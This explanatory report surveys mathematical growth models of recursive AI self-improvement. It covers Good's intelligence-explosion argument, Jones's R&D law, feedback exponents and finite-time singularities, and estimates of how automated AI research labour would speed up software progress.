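# Mathematical Growth Models of Recursive Self-Improvement and the Intelligence Explosion

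## What does a growth model of self-improving AI describe?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems do some of the research that produces better AI systems, which then do more of it. A growth model describes this process with equations that relate the speed of AI progress to the human researchers, AI systems and computing hardware used in AI research. AI systems are both an input to this progress and a product of it, and the equations show whether that feedback makes progress speed up, stay steady or die away.

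### Good's argument and the step it omits

The statistician I. J. Good published the founding argument in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Alan Turing had suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and Good had described the mechanism in 1959, as Muehlhauser recounts in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). The 1965 paper defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and there would then "unquestionably" be what he named an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. It would be the last invention people need make, he wrote, provided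 it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vernor Vinge quotes this condition in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, but some later writers drop it.

Good's intelligence explosion does not follow from his premises. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 per cent better than itself. The successor has fewer easy ideas left to find and manages a 5 per cent improvement, the next machine manages 2.5 per cent, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine designs a better one, as Good required, but none is ever more than about 21 per cent better than the first. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) likewise argue, in economic terms, that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or part of the feedback loop becomes a bottleneck. Good's claim therefore depends on how quickly the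 machines get better at finding improvements compared with how quickly improvements get harder to find.

### Levels, growth rates and elasticity

Most models track one main quantity, software quality (A), which is how much AI capability or work you get from a fixed amount of compute (computing hardware and the time it runs). Labour (L) is the number of researchers, human or artificial. Compute (C) is used to train AI systems, run them and test new ideas in experiments. Research effort combines human labour, AI labour and compute for experiments.

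Cunningham and colleagues measure A as the inverse of the training compute that a system needs to reach a given level of capability. OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in 2019. By 2026, the training time needed to match its accuracy at predicting text had fallen by a factor of 700, so the level of A, measured against GPT-2, had risen 700-fold. The growth rate of A is its proportional change per year, which was a factor of about 2.5, or a doubling roughly every nine months, if the pace was even. Another seven years at the same pace would multiply the level by 700 again without any acceleration. Progress accelerates only if the growth rate rises, so a high level of A is not evidence of acceleration.

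Modellers prefer to define A as efficiency rather than intelligence because nobody agrees on a scale for intelligence. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic strength score, whose ratios give the odds that one player beats another, and on that score the same programs have improved exponentially. Efficiency gains are less open to dispute because they can be measured as reductions in the compute needed. However, a model of efficiency describes what Ord calls an "efficiency explosion", an ever larger supply of the same kind of researcher, whereas Good had ever cleverer machines in mind. Ord regards an efficiency explosion as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also put their research into becoming more intelligent.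 Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, would like A to cover both kinds of gain, but acknowledge that it is unclear how to weigh one against the other.

Economists measure how strongly an output responds to an input by its elasticity, which is the percentage change in the output when that input changes by 1 per cent and the other inputs stay the same. If a laboratory adds 1 per cent to its research staff and its rate of discovery rises by 0.6 per cent, the elasticity is 0.6. If the elasticity is the same at every staff size, the rate of discovery is proportional to staff raised to the power 0.6, so doubling the staff multiplies the rate by 2^0.6, or about 1.5.

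For self-improvement the elasticity to watch is that of dA/dt, the amount of improvement per unit of time, with respect to A itself. The simplest growth model treats it as a constant, the feedback exponent p:

dA/dt = kA^p

The constant k sets the overall speed. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before it. In every case in the table, the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Growth | p | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | All later doublings together |
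|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 | no limit |
| Exponential | 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | no limit |
| Hyperbolic | 2 | 12 months | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 months |

Values of p between zero and one give growth faster than linear and slower than exponential. For example, p = ½ gives quadratic growth. When p is above one, each doubling time is shorter than the last by a constant factor, so the doubling times have a finite sum. In the hyperbolic row, infinitely many doublings fit inside 24 months. The doubling dates converge on a finite-time singularity, a point before which A passes every finite level.

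### Jones's law of motion

To get from the abstract exponent p to something that researchers could measure, the models need an account of how research effort turns into discoveries. They take it from the economics of innovation. In the early 1990s many growth models, Paul Romer's among them, implied that an economy with more research would grow permanently faster. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised countries contradicted this "scale effect" and modified Romer's model to fit. The equation at the centre of his version is

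dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

The variable A represents the stock of technology in Jones's economic model and software quality in models of AI. The constant δ is a researcher's productivity.

The exponent λ measures the returns to parallel labour. Researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's results and lose time to coordination, so doubling their number usually produces less than twice as many discoveries. Economists call this the stepping-on-toes effect, and λ is below one when it occurs.

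The difficulty exponent β measures the fishing-out effect: the easy ideas go first. Its meaning is clearer after dividing both sides by A, which turns the left side into a growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = δ L^λ A^(−β)

With a constant number of researchers and β above zero, the growth rate falls as A rises. If β is 0.5, for example, a fourfold rise in A halves the growth rate. If β is also below one, the researchers still add more to A each year in absolute terms, but each addition is a smaller percentage of A.

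The growth rate stays steady when the rise in L^λ offsets the fall in A^(−β), which requires λ times the growth rate of the number of researchers to equal β times the growth rate of A. If β is twice λ, a research workforce growing at 4 per cent a year sustains technological growth of 2 per cent. The long-run growth rate in Jones's model therefore depends on population growth, because population ultimately limits the number of researchers.

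Historical evidence supports the pessimistic case. Cunningham and colleagues report, citing measurements by Bloom and colleagues, that the elasticity of new ideas to existing ones is well below one in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Steady progress in these industries has required more and more research. This evidence suggests that accumulated knowledge alone does not produce Good's explosion.

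Once AI systems can do the research, doubling software efficiency doubles the number of artificial researchers that the same hardware can run. Labour then equals compute times software quality, L = CA. This dependence of L on A represents Good's loop, and β represents the step he left out. If all research is automated and compute is constant, progress accelerates when the returns to research, r = λ/β, exceed one.

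### From informal argument to economic models

Eighteen years after Jones published his equation, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that hardly anyone had formalised Good's thesis. He cited a 2010 survey by Anders Sandberg, who had found many models of economic and technological speed-up but a "notable lack of models" of an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky framed the problem as one of "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional thinking ability an AI gains by using its present ability to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. The philosopher David Chalmers had made a similar point in his proportionality thesis, that a given increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

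Yudkowsky illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. The number that mattered there was k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron gave rise to. He then sketched three positions on AI:

- With k below one there is an "intelligence fizzle", because most interesting problems demand exponentially more computing power for each further step in performance.
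- With k slightly above one there is an "intelligence combustion", in which AI speeds up economic growth gradually, as the world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades with intelligent people reinvesting their discoveries.
- With k far above one there is an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky's argument for it ran through human evolution, which had not needed exponentially more selection to produce each large gain in cognition.

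Each argument relies on a historical precedent, and the precedents support different conclusions. The nuclear reactor is also an imperfect analogy. A constant multiplication factor k above one produces exponential growth, a fixed percentage per unit of time, whereas the more extreme claims about AI require a percentage that rises. Yudkowsky said that he did not intend to argue by analogy. He wanted each side to next write down its return curve explicitly enough that historical evidence could refute it.

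Computer scientists had made some attempts of that kind, beginning with Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model, but the work that became influential came from economics. Cunningham and colleagues trace the present literature to a 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones on automation and explosive growth, and to Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-based model of AI takeoff. Much of the work since then starts from Jones's equation. The equation meets Yudkowsky's request fairly well, because researchers can try to estimate λ and β from past research, and a low enough ratio of λ to β rules out acceleration. It doesn't cover what minds much cleverer than any human researcher could discover, which Sandberg had thought was the hardest part of the problem.

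### Two meanings of "intelligence explosion"

The term "recursive self-improvement", which Yudkowsky popularised in the 2000s, still has no settled meaning, even though the mathematics has settled. Cunningham and colleagues observe that some writers apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include almost every technology in history. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Ord deliberately uses it for research done almost entirely by humans, research done without them, and everything in between, including cases where the gains fizzle out.

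Two papers that appeared within weeks of each other define "intelligence explosion" differently. Cunningham and colleagues use the term for a mathematical property of a growth path, in which AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time, while Chan and colleagues mean a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Either can occur without the other. If A followed the hyperbolic pattern in the table but took fifty years to double the first time, it would reach a singularity after a century but look unremarkable for most of that time. If progress instead accelerated for two years and then levelled off at twenty times its old pace, it would compress years of advances into months without reaching a singularity.

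Self-sustaining acceleration lies between the two. It occurs when the growth rate of AI progress rises without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or compute. Chan and colleagues consider it necessary for an explosion, as they define it, when better software alone drives the process. They do not consider it sufficient, since the acceleration can be too weak or too brief to compress years of progress into months. They also leave open exactly how to detect when an explosion begins.

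### What a singularity in a model means

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinite capability. An equation with a singularity must stop being true before the singularity's date, because some factor it leaves out becomes dominant. Physicists interpret singularities in their models the same way. Good exponential models also hold only for a limited time. A population may grow exponentially for a long time before crowding, negligible at first, slows its growth and makes the curve S-shaped. Hyperbolic growth can likewise fit the early part of a process that later flattens, and the fit may cover a very large range of capability even if it covers only a short time.

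In an example from Chan and colleagues, the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or roughly 17 months, progress runs at more than ten times its original speed. Software quality has by then improved 500-fold, less than the 700-fold gain on the GPT-2 yardstick between 2019 and 2026. The full infinite series takes only about 19 months, so the infinitely many remaining doublings all fall in the last two. One can take the first 17 months seriously as a scenario and give the last two no credence.

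The equation may also fail sooner than that, because some problems have to be solved in sequence however many researchers are available, and hardware speed is limited. Chan and colleagues add that economists have checked such models against growth of a few per cent a year, far slower than an intelligence explosion would be.

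## When does progress fade, stay exponential or accelerate?

The growth equation dA/dt = kA^p has an exact solution. Dividing both sides by A^p and adding up the changes from a starting level A₀ gives, for any p other than one,

A^(1−p) = A₀^(1−p) + (1 − p)kt

The solution is easier to read in terms of the growth rate of A, which is g = kA^(p−1). If the growth rate starts at g₀, then

1/g = 1/g₀ − (p − 1)t

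The quantity 1/g is the time A would take to multiply by e, about 2.7, if its current growth rate held. According to the equation, this time changes by the same amount every month, and whether it lengthens or shortens depends only on whether p is above or below one.

When p is below one, the time lengthens. If p is 0.5 and the time starts at 12 months, it reaches 18 months after a year and 60 months after eight years. Progress fades in that A's percentage growth rate falls towards zero, but A keeps rising and eventually passes any level. It grows as a power of time, with exponent 1/(1 − p). Jones's law gives this pattern when the number of researchers is constant, since p is then 1 − β. Groth, Koch and Steger (2006) used this case in *Rethinking the Concept of Long-Run Economic Growth* to argue that economists need a broader idea of regular growth than exponential growth.

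When p equals one, the time never changes and A grows exponentially. When p is above one, the time shrinks steadily and reaches zero at the date

t* = 1/((p − 1)g₀)

This is the finite-time singularity. It comes sooner if progress starts faster or if p is larger. For every p above one, the growth rate is g₀/(1 − t/t*), so it reaches twice its initial value halfway to the singularity, ten times after 90 per cent of the time and a hundred times after 99 per cent.

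### Why exponential growth is a knife-edge

Growth is exponential only if p is exactly one, and nothing in the equation moves p towards that value, so economists call this condition a knife-edge. Critics have used this point against growth models that assume an exponent of one without giving a reason, an argument known as the linearity critique. Growiec replies that this objection applies far too widely to disqualify any particular model, because steady exponential growth always depends on some condition that typical parameter values do not satisfy. In Jones's model, for example, the number of researchers must grow exponentially.

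Whether p is slightly above or slightly below one makes a large difference only in the long run. Suppose the first doubling of A takes a year. With p at 1.01, the singularity is about 145 years away, and the growth rate rises by only 7 per cent in the first ten years. With p at 0.99, the growth rate takes roughly the same 145 years to fall by half. Nobody could distinguish either path from an exponential using a decade of noisy data. The fairly steady AI progress of recent years does not show that p is close to one either, because the numbers of researchers and chips were also growing, for reasons outside the loop.

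Growth could also stay near exponential for reasons unrelated to the value of p, if governments or companies deliberately slowed AI research whenever it seemed too fast and eased the limits whenever it seemed too slow. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson suggest this in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and compare it to the response to COVID, when governments tightened restrictions as cases rose and relaxed them as cases fell.

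### From Jones's law to the feedback exponent

Once AI systems do all the research, Jones's law becomes a case of the power-law equation. Substituting compute times software quality, CA, for research labour gives

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If compute is constant, δC^λ is a constant too and takes the place of k. The feedback exponent is therefore

p = 1 + λ − β

It is above one when λ is larger than β or, equivalently, since β is positive, when r = λ/β is above one. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) writes the same threshold as φ + λ > 1, where φ = 1 − β.

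Compute appears only in the constant. A company that doubled its hardware once and then kept it fixed would multiply the speed of progress by 2^λ at every level of A. That would make a singularity arrive sooner if one was already coming, but it could not turn fading progress into accelerating progress.

Even without automation, r is the number of times A doubles each time a steadily growing research workforce doubles. Under full automation, each doubling of A also doubles the workforce, so progress accelerates if r is above one.

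### A toy model of researchers writing papers

Eth and Davidson illustrate the threshold with a model simple enough to work out by hand. All research consists of writing papers, each of which represents a small amount of progress. Each automated researcher writes one paper a month. This rate never rises, but the papers reduce the computing power each researcher needs, so every doubling of efficiency lets the same hardware run twice as many. The model starts with one researcher, who needs two papers for the first doubling. The number of papers needed for later doublings is the assumption that varies.

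| Outcome | Papers needed for each doubling | Researchers at work | Months for each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fizzle | 2, 6, 18 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| Exponential | 2, 4, 8 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Explosion | 2, 3, 4.5 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 1.5, 1.125 |

Improvements get harder to find in all three rows. In the bottom row, difficulty rises by only half with each doubling while the workforce doubles, so each doubling takes 75 per cent as long as the last and the dates converge on a singularity at eight months. The threshold between slowing and accelerating progress is a doubling of difficulty. In Jones's notation, λ is one because two researchers write twice as many papers as one, and the number of papers needed rises by a factor of 2^β with each doubling. Tripling difficulty corresponds to an r of about 0.63, and a 50 per cent rise to an r of about 1.71.

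Progress that eventually fizzles can still be fast at first. Forethought considers a case in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. That may be comparable to the yearly improvement of the best AI systems when the report appeared in 2025, but that figure included hardware growth, while this improvement would happen on fixed hardware and start from systems that could already do AI research. If r is 3, the doublings after the first month take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the singularity arrives less than three months after full automation. The sign of r − 1 determines what happens eventually, but the starting speed may matter more in the first year.

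Forethought gives two reasons to expect each doubling of research to produce the same number of software doublings, whatever the level of A. The theoretical reason is that a new idea tends to improve software by some percentage rather than by a fixed amount, while each further idea takes more work than the last. The other is an analogy with experience curves. In industries such as aerospace and shipbuilding, costs have fallen by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production doubled, and for transistors and solar panels the pattern has lasted for decades. But producing more solar panels is different from doing research on them, and Forethought acknowledges that a mistake here could overturn its whole analysis.

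The value of r cannot stay constant forever. Chan and colleagues note that it must eventually fall below one because computation has physical limits. Progress can therefore accelerate for a long time and then fade.

### Two quantities called r

The letter r means different things in these papers. Chan and colleagues and Forethought use it for the ratio λ/β. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord uses it for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which this report calls p. Both quantities cross one when λ = β, so a reader who confuses them will still be right about whether progress accelerates, but can be badly wrong about how fast.

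Confusing the ratio λ/β with the exponent is easy to miss because the two are equal whenever β is one. Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which gives a ratio of 1.386 and an exponent of 1.39. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.36, the ratio is still about 1.39, but the exponent drops to 1.14.

### How soon progress becomes ten times as fast

How fast growth accelerates depends on λ − β, because the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Chan and colleagues took λ and β for their 17-month scenario from averages of estimates for three fields of AI research. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76 per cent as long. The growth rate rises tenfold after log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5, doublings of A.

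For the first doubling they used 4.5 months, an estimate of how long software improvements alone currently take to double training efficiency. Rounding up to nine doublings, they added the lengths together:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, developers would make as much progress in about five weeks as they make in a year at today's pace. In the exact solution, the tenfold speed-up comes 90 per cent of the way through the 19 months to the singularity, which is again about 17 months.

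In the next table, r stays at 1.39 and λ varies. Chan and colleagues give only the 76 per cent and the 17 months. The other results come from applying the same formulas with the same first doubling of 4.5 months.

| | λ = 1.40 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty exponent β | 1.01 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Difference λ − β | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 76% | 82% | 91% |
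| Time until progress is ten times as fast | 17 months | 23 months | 44 months |
| Improvement in software by then | 370-fold | 3,900-fold | 15 million-fold |
| Singularity | 19 months | 26 months | 49 months |

The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, and λ − β determines how quickly. Because λ − β = λ(1 − 1/r), the acceleration for a given r is proportional to λ, so an estimate of r alone isn't enough to predict a date.

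The row for software improvement may matter more than the months. If λ is 0.5, software has to become 15 million times as efficient before progress is ten times as fast, compared with 370 times if λ is 1.40. Nobody knows whether a 15-million-fold gain is possible on fixed hardware. If it isn't, progress with λ at 0.5 never becomes ten times as fast, even though r started well above one.

A λ of 1.40 is also odd. It implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of discovery by 2.6, whereas duplicated work and coordination are usually expected to keep λ at or below one. Chan and colleagues warn that historical estimates of r may be too high because compute grew alongside the research workforce, so some of the gains credited to researchers may have come from hardware. If the same problem inflates λ, their estimate of 17 months is too short for that reason alone. Capping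 λ at one while leaving r unchanged lengthens it to 23 months.

However, a faster start would shorten all the times in the table, because they are proportional to the first doubling time. The 4.5-month figure reflects a field in which people still do much of the research. Forethought's rough guess is that fully automated research would start with a doubling time of a month or two, because companies could run so many AI researchers at once. With Chan and colleagues' exponents and a first doubling of one month, progress would reach ten times that faster starting pace in under four months.

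An earlier model, from Kendiukhov's (2020) *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, has a much larger difference between λ and β. It assumes that AI's growth rate is proportional to the intelligence of whoever engineers it. As long as the engineers are human, that intelligence is constant and AI improves exponentially. Once AI matches them, it takes over the engineering, and the equation becomes dA/dt = kA². An exponent of two requires λ − β to equal one. If λ is no higher than one, β can't be above zero, so the model, like Good's argument, leaves out the possibility that improvements get harder to find.

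As an illustration, Kendiukhov measured AI by processor performance, which doubled every 18 months, and supposed that humans were 100 times ahead in 2019. Under these assumptions, AI would catch up in ten years and reach the singularity 2.2 years later. Kendiukhov treats this total of about 12 years as a lower bound. Misjudging the human lead by a factor of ten moves the date by only about five years. The exponent p matters more, since a value of 1.1 would lengthen the final stage from 2.2 years to 22. Adding random fluctuations to the model delayed the explosion in some simulations and prevented it in others. Large fluctuations could also make hyperbolic growth look exponential.

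### Does AI labour grow in proportion to software quality?

The derivation of r > 1 assumes that L = CA, so doubling software quality doubles the amount of AI research labour. In the first of two cases that Chan and colleagues consider, all progress comes from reducing the compute needed to run AI systems, and the assumption holds almost by definition.

In the second case, progress makes systems cheaper to train, and developers spend the savings on training more capable ones. This gives them better researchers rather than more of them. Keeping L proportional to A then requires assuming that doubling training efficiency makes the workforce as productive as doubling its size would. Chan and colleagues call this assumption potentially questionable.

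Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, replaces the assumption with a parameter. If a 1 per cent rise in A increases the research that AI systems do per unit of compute by η per cent, then AI labour is proportional to A^η and the feedback exponent becomes

p = 1 + λη − β

Progress accelerates only if λη is larger than β, or equivalently if η is above 1/r. With Chan and colleagues' figures, the threshold is 0.72, so each doubling of software quality must add at least 65 per cent to effective research labour. If η is 0.5, each doubling adds 41 per cent and takes 24 per cent longer than the last. If capability gains are worth more than the standard assumption allows and η is 1.5, the singularity arrives in about eight and a half months instead of 19. A modest change in η can therefore determine whether progress accelerates or slows, especially when r is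 only slightly above one.

Forethought counts a capability improvement as a doubling of software when it raises AI's cognitive output as much as a doubling of efficiency would. This makes η equal to one by definition, but it moves the uncertainty into β, because it is still unclear how quickly improvements of that size get harder to make. Tadepalli points out that the level of technology has no natural unit, so data can determine only the combination λη/β, not η and β separately.

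The definition causes trouble when researchers measure β on one scale and apply it on another. According to Chan and colleagues, existing estimates of r for AI research use training efficiency, but the size of an automated workforce depends most directly on the cost of running systems. They say nobody knows how similar r is on the two measures. If training efficiency rises quickly while running costs fall slowly, the automated workforce could grow too slowly for progress to accelerate, even with a measured r above one.

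Cunningham and colleagues show that capability accelerates exactly when training efficiency does, provided that a 1 per cent gain in efficiency always brings the same percentage gain in capability. If that percentage is rising, capability can accelerate while efficiency grows at a steady rate, and if it is falling, efficiency can accelerate without capability accelerating. Their condition for acceleration therefore includes an extra term for the change in the percentage. The condition applies only locally, at the elasticities' values at a given moment.

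Tadepalli's deeper objection is to adding up researchers at all. Jones's law treats research labour as a single quantity, which implies that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. On this logic, some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible. Chan and colleagues share the doubt, and take it as a reason to think that capability gains may be worth more than the standard assumption allows, which would raise p and make acceleration more likely. Tadepalli instead adds a second requirement to λη > β. AI systems must also take over, quickly enough, the research tasks that only humans can currently do, because the people doing those tasks will otherwise limit progress, however many AI copies work on the rest.

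## How does the size of a research project change the pace of software progress?

In Jones's equation, making a research project m times as large immediately multiplies the pace of software progress by m^λ. If λ is 0.5, an AI company's software improves about 3.2 times as fast when it employs ten times as many researchers or, once AI systems do the research, buys ten times as much compute to run them. How the pace changes after that depends on whether humans or AI systems do the research.

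Suppose a company has only human researchers and doubles its staff every 15 months. With β at 0.4, that is just enough to double A every 12 months. The company then multiplies its staff by ten overnight and goes back to doubling it every 15 months.

| Time since the expansion | Time A takes to double at its current rate | A compared with no expansion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 months | the same |
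| 2.5 years | 7.9 months | 6 times |
| 5 years | 9.9 months | 11 times |
| 10 years | 11.5 months | 16 times |
| Long run | 12 months | 18 times |

The speed-up is temporary because the larger staff uses up the easier ideas sooner. The growth rate, δL^λ A^(−β), returns to its old value once A^β has risen by the same factor as L^λ. By then A has risen by a factor of m^(λ/β), which is 10^1.25, or about 18, in this example. Economists call this lasting gain a level effect, as opposed to a growth effect, which would change the growth rate permanently. The gain puts the company about 50 months ahead of where it would have been. For any λ and β, this lead equals the time its staff would have taken to grow tenfold at the ordinary rate of hiring.

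Level effects can last long enough to look like growth effects. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones argues that the United States has grown faster than its long-run rate for more than fifty years. He attributes this to rising education, better allocation of resources and a rising share of effort going into research. None of these trends can continue forever, so he thinks growth could slow markedly.

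Under full automation, every gain in A also adds labour, so the same exponents now give an r of 1.25 and progress accelerates. If A initially takes 12 months to double, the singularity is 14.4 years away, or 4.6 years with ten times the compute. The larger project passes through the same levels of A 3.2 times as fast, so the time to the singularity shrinks by a factor of m^λ.

If β were 0.6 instead of 0.4, progress would slow in a project of any size, with each doubling taking 7 per cent longer than the last. The larger project would still end up with software nearly 100,000 times as good as the smaller one's.

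### Why λ is hard to pin down

Published values of λ differ widely. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, starts from a value of about 0.4 that Erdil and colleagues found for human labour on the chess program Stockfish. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses ¾ in a calculation for the whole economy, and Chan and colleagues' average for AI research is 1.40. Multiplying a workforce by ten would speed up progress 2.5-fold, 5.6-fold or 25-fold, depending on which value is right.

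The exponent also depends on whether the input is measured in labour or money. *GATE* lowers it to 0.14 for money, because it assumes that 1 per cent more spending brings only about 0.35 per cent more research labour. Ten times the budget would then speed up progress by 38 per cent.

Much of the disagreement persists because steady growth can be used to estimate only the ratio of λ to β. If staff doubles every 15 months and software every 12, then λ = 0.5 with β = 0.4 and λ = 1 with β = 0.8 both fit the record perfectly. Their predictions differ only when staff growth departs from its trend. A sudden tenfold increase in staff would speed up progress 3.2-fold under the first pair and tenfold under the second.

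AI agents make it cheap to expand a research project suddenly. In *AgentRxiv* (2025), automated laboratories wrote research papers and used each other's findings to raise accuracy on a benchmark. A single laboratory reached 78.2 per cent after 40 papers. Three laboratories working in parallel wrote 120 papers, at a total cost of about $280, and reached 79.8 per cent. They passed performance milestones sooner, but sometimes ran similar experiments without knowing of each other's results. The small gain in accuracy suggests a λ well below one, but we can't estimate λ from it, because the last few points may have been harder to get, and a high β would also produce a small gain.

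### Ten copies or ten times the speed

In one month, ten copies of a researcher do as many hours of work as one copy running ten times as fast. The fast copy does its ten months of work in sequence, so it can use what it learns in each to plan the next. The ten slower copies start from the same knowledge and have to choose most of their experiments before seeing each other's results.

Running every researcher s times as fast multiplies the pace of software progress by s, because the same work takes 1/s of the time. Having N times as many researchers multiplies the pace by only N^λ. If λ is 0.5, making researchers ten times as fast speeds up progress by a factor of 10, while having ten times as many speeds it up by a factor of about 3.2. The full factor of 10 requires everything the researchers wait for, such as training runs, to speed up as well.

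Some work allows no exchange of copies for speed. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, argue that problems in mathematical reasoning, physical simulation and sequential decision-making require steps that each depend on the one before, so nobody can divide them efficiently among many processors. A formula from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, gives the cost. If a fraction f of a job has to happen in sequence and N workers share the rest, the job goes faster by a factor of

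1/(f + (1 − f)/N)

If a fifth of a job must be done sequentially, ten workers finish it 3.6 times as fast as one worker, and no number of workers can finish it more than five times as fast. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies this formula, known as Amdahl's law, to teams of AI agents, treating the parts of a task that still need human thought as the sequential fraction. It also cites Brooks's law, under which communication overhead on a late project rises with the square of the number of people added.

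Under Gustafson's law, by contrast, extra workers can take on more problems in the same time instead of finishing one problem sooner. For example, a laboratory could test a thousand unrelated changes to a training method at once. A large workforce would therefore be most useful where research consists of many separate small improvements, and least useful where each advance builds on the previous one.

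### An automated workforce of millions

The number of AI researchers that a company could run shows how much λ matters. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough compute for running models to generate about 10^13 tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 5 × 10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, and the estimate takes this as one researcher's output for a working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

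The leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. The next table compares the automated workforce with a human staff of 5,000 and raises their ratio to a fixed power.

| λ | Speed-up with 2 million | With 20 million | With 200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 63 | 200 |
| 0.75 | 89 | 500 | 2,800 |
| 1.40 | 4,400 | 110,000 | 2.8 million |

The bottom row can't be right, because a 4,400-fold speed-up would cut the doubling time of training efficiency from the present 4.5 months to 45 minutes. Chan and colleagues use a λ of 1.40 in their 17-month scenario, but that scenario starts from today's pace, so they never apply the exponent to the jump from thousands of researchers to millions. Either λ is far lower at that scale or something other than labour determines the pace.

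The estimate of 20 million is shaky. It counts all the compute OpenAI has for running models, leaving none for customers, and assumes that expert-level systems will need about as much compute to run as today's. The number of tokens a model produces in eight hours also doesn't show whether it has done a day's research.

A token count also doesn't show how many copies are running or how fast each one works. The same 10^13 tokens could come from 20 million AI researchers at human speed or from 400,000 at fifty times human speed. With λ at 0.5, the first workforce would make progress 63 times as fast as the human staff and the second about 450 times as fast, again assuming that nothing else slows them down.

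### Slower and faster laboratories

Chan and colleagues suggest judging such numbers by considering the reverse case. They say AI progress would probably slow dramatically if today's researchers were "ten times fewer or slower". If λ is 0.5, cutting the number of researchers would slow progress less than cutting their speed. A tenth of the researchers would make progress at 32 per cent of today's pace, while today's full number working at a tenth of the speed would make progress at 10 per cent.

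In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland develop the comparison into a thought experiment about three companies. All three have the same total compute, equal to 10 million years of work by one Nvidia H100 chip, but very different amounts of labour.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
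| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Typical of a leading company that has hired fast | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company with AI researchers that work fifty times as fast as people, so they do fifty years of work in one. Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so he expects automation to speed up progress by at least ten times, with a best guess of twenty.

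The staff numbers already account for crowding. Greenblatt and Lifland made the first increase in staff only fivefold and the second fiftyfold, which they say is roughly equivalent to a λ of 0.7 for the first few thousand researchers and 0.3 beyond that. Even with a λ of 0.3, fifty times the speed and fifty times the staff would multiply the pace by about 160. A best guess of twenty therefore implies that most of the advantage is lost, presumably because AutomatedCorp has no more compute for experiments than NormalCorp does.

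The comparison might be lopsided because companies choose their mix of researchers and chips to suit present conditions, so a large loss of labour could hurt them more than a large gain would help. Similarly, a wheat farmer would lose most of the crop with a hundredth of the water but gain little from a hundred times as much. Greenblatt is sceptical of this argument because the compute available for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without research stopping for lack of people. He also imagines aliens who are fifty times slower than humans. NormalCorp would look as extraordinary to them as AutomatedCorp looks to us, and he sees no reason to think that returns to labour start to collapse right at human speed.

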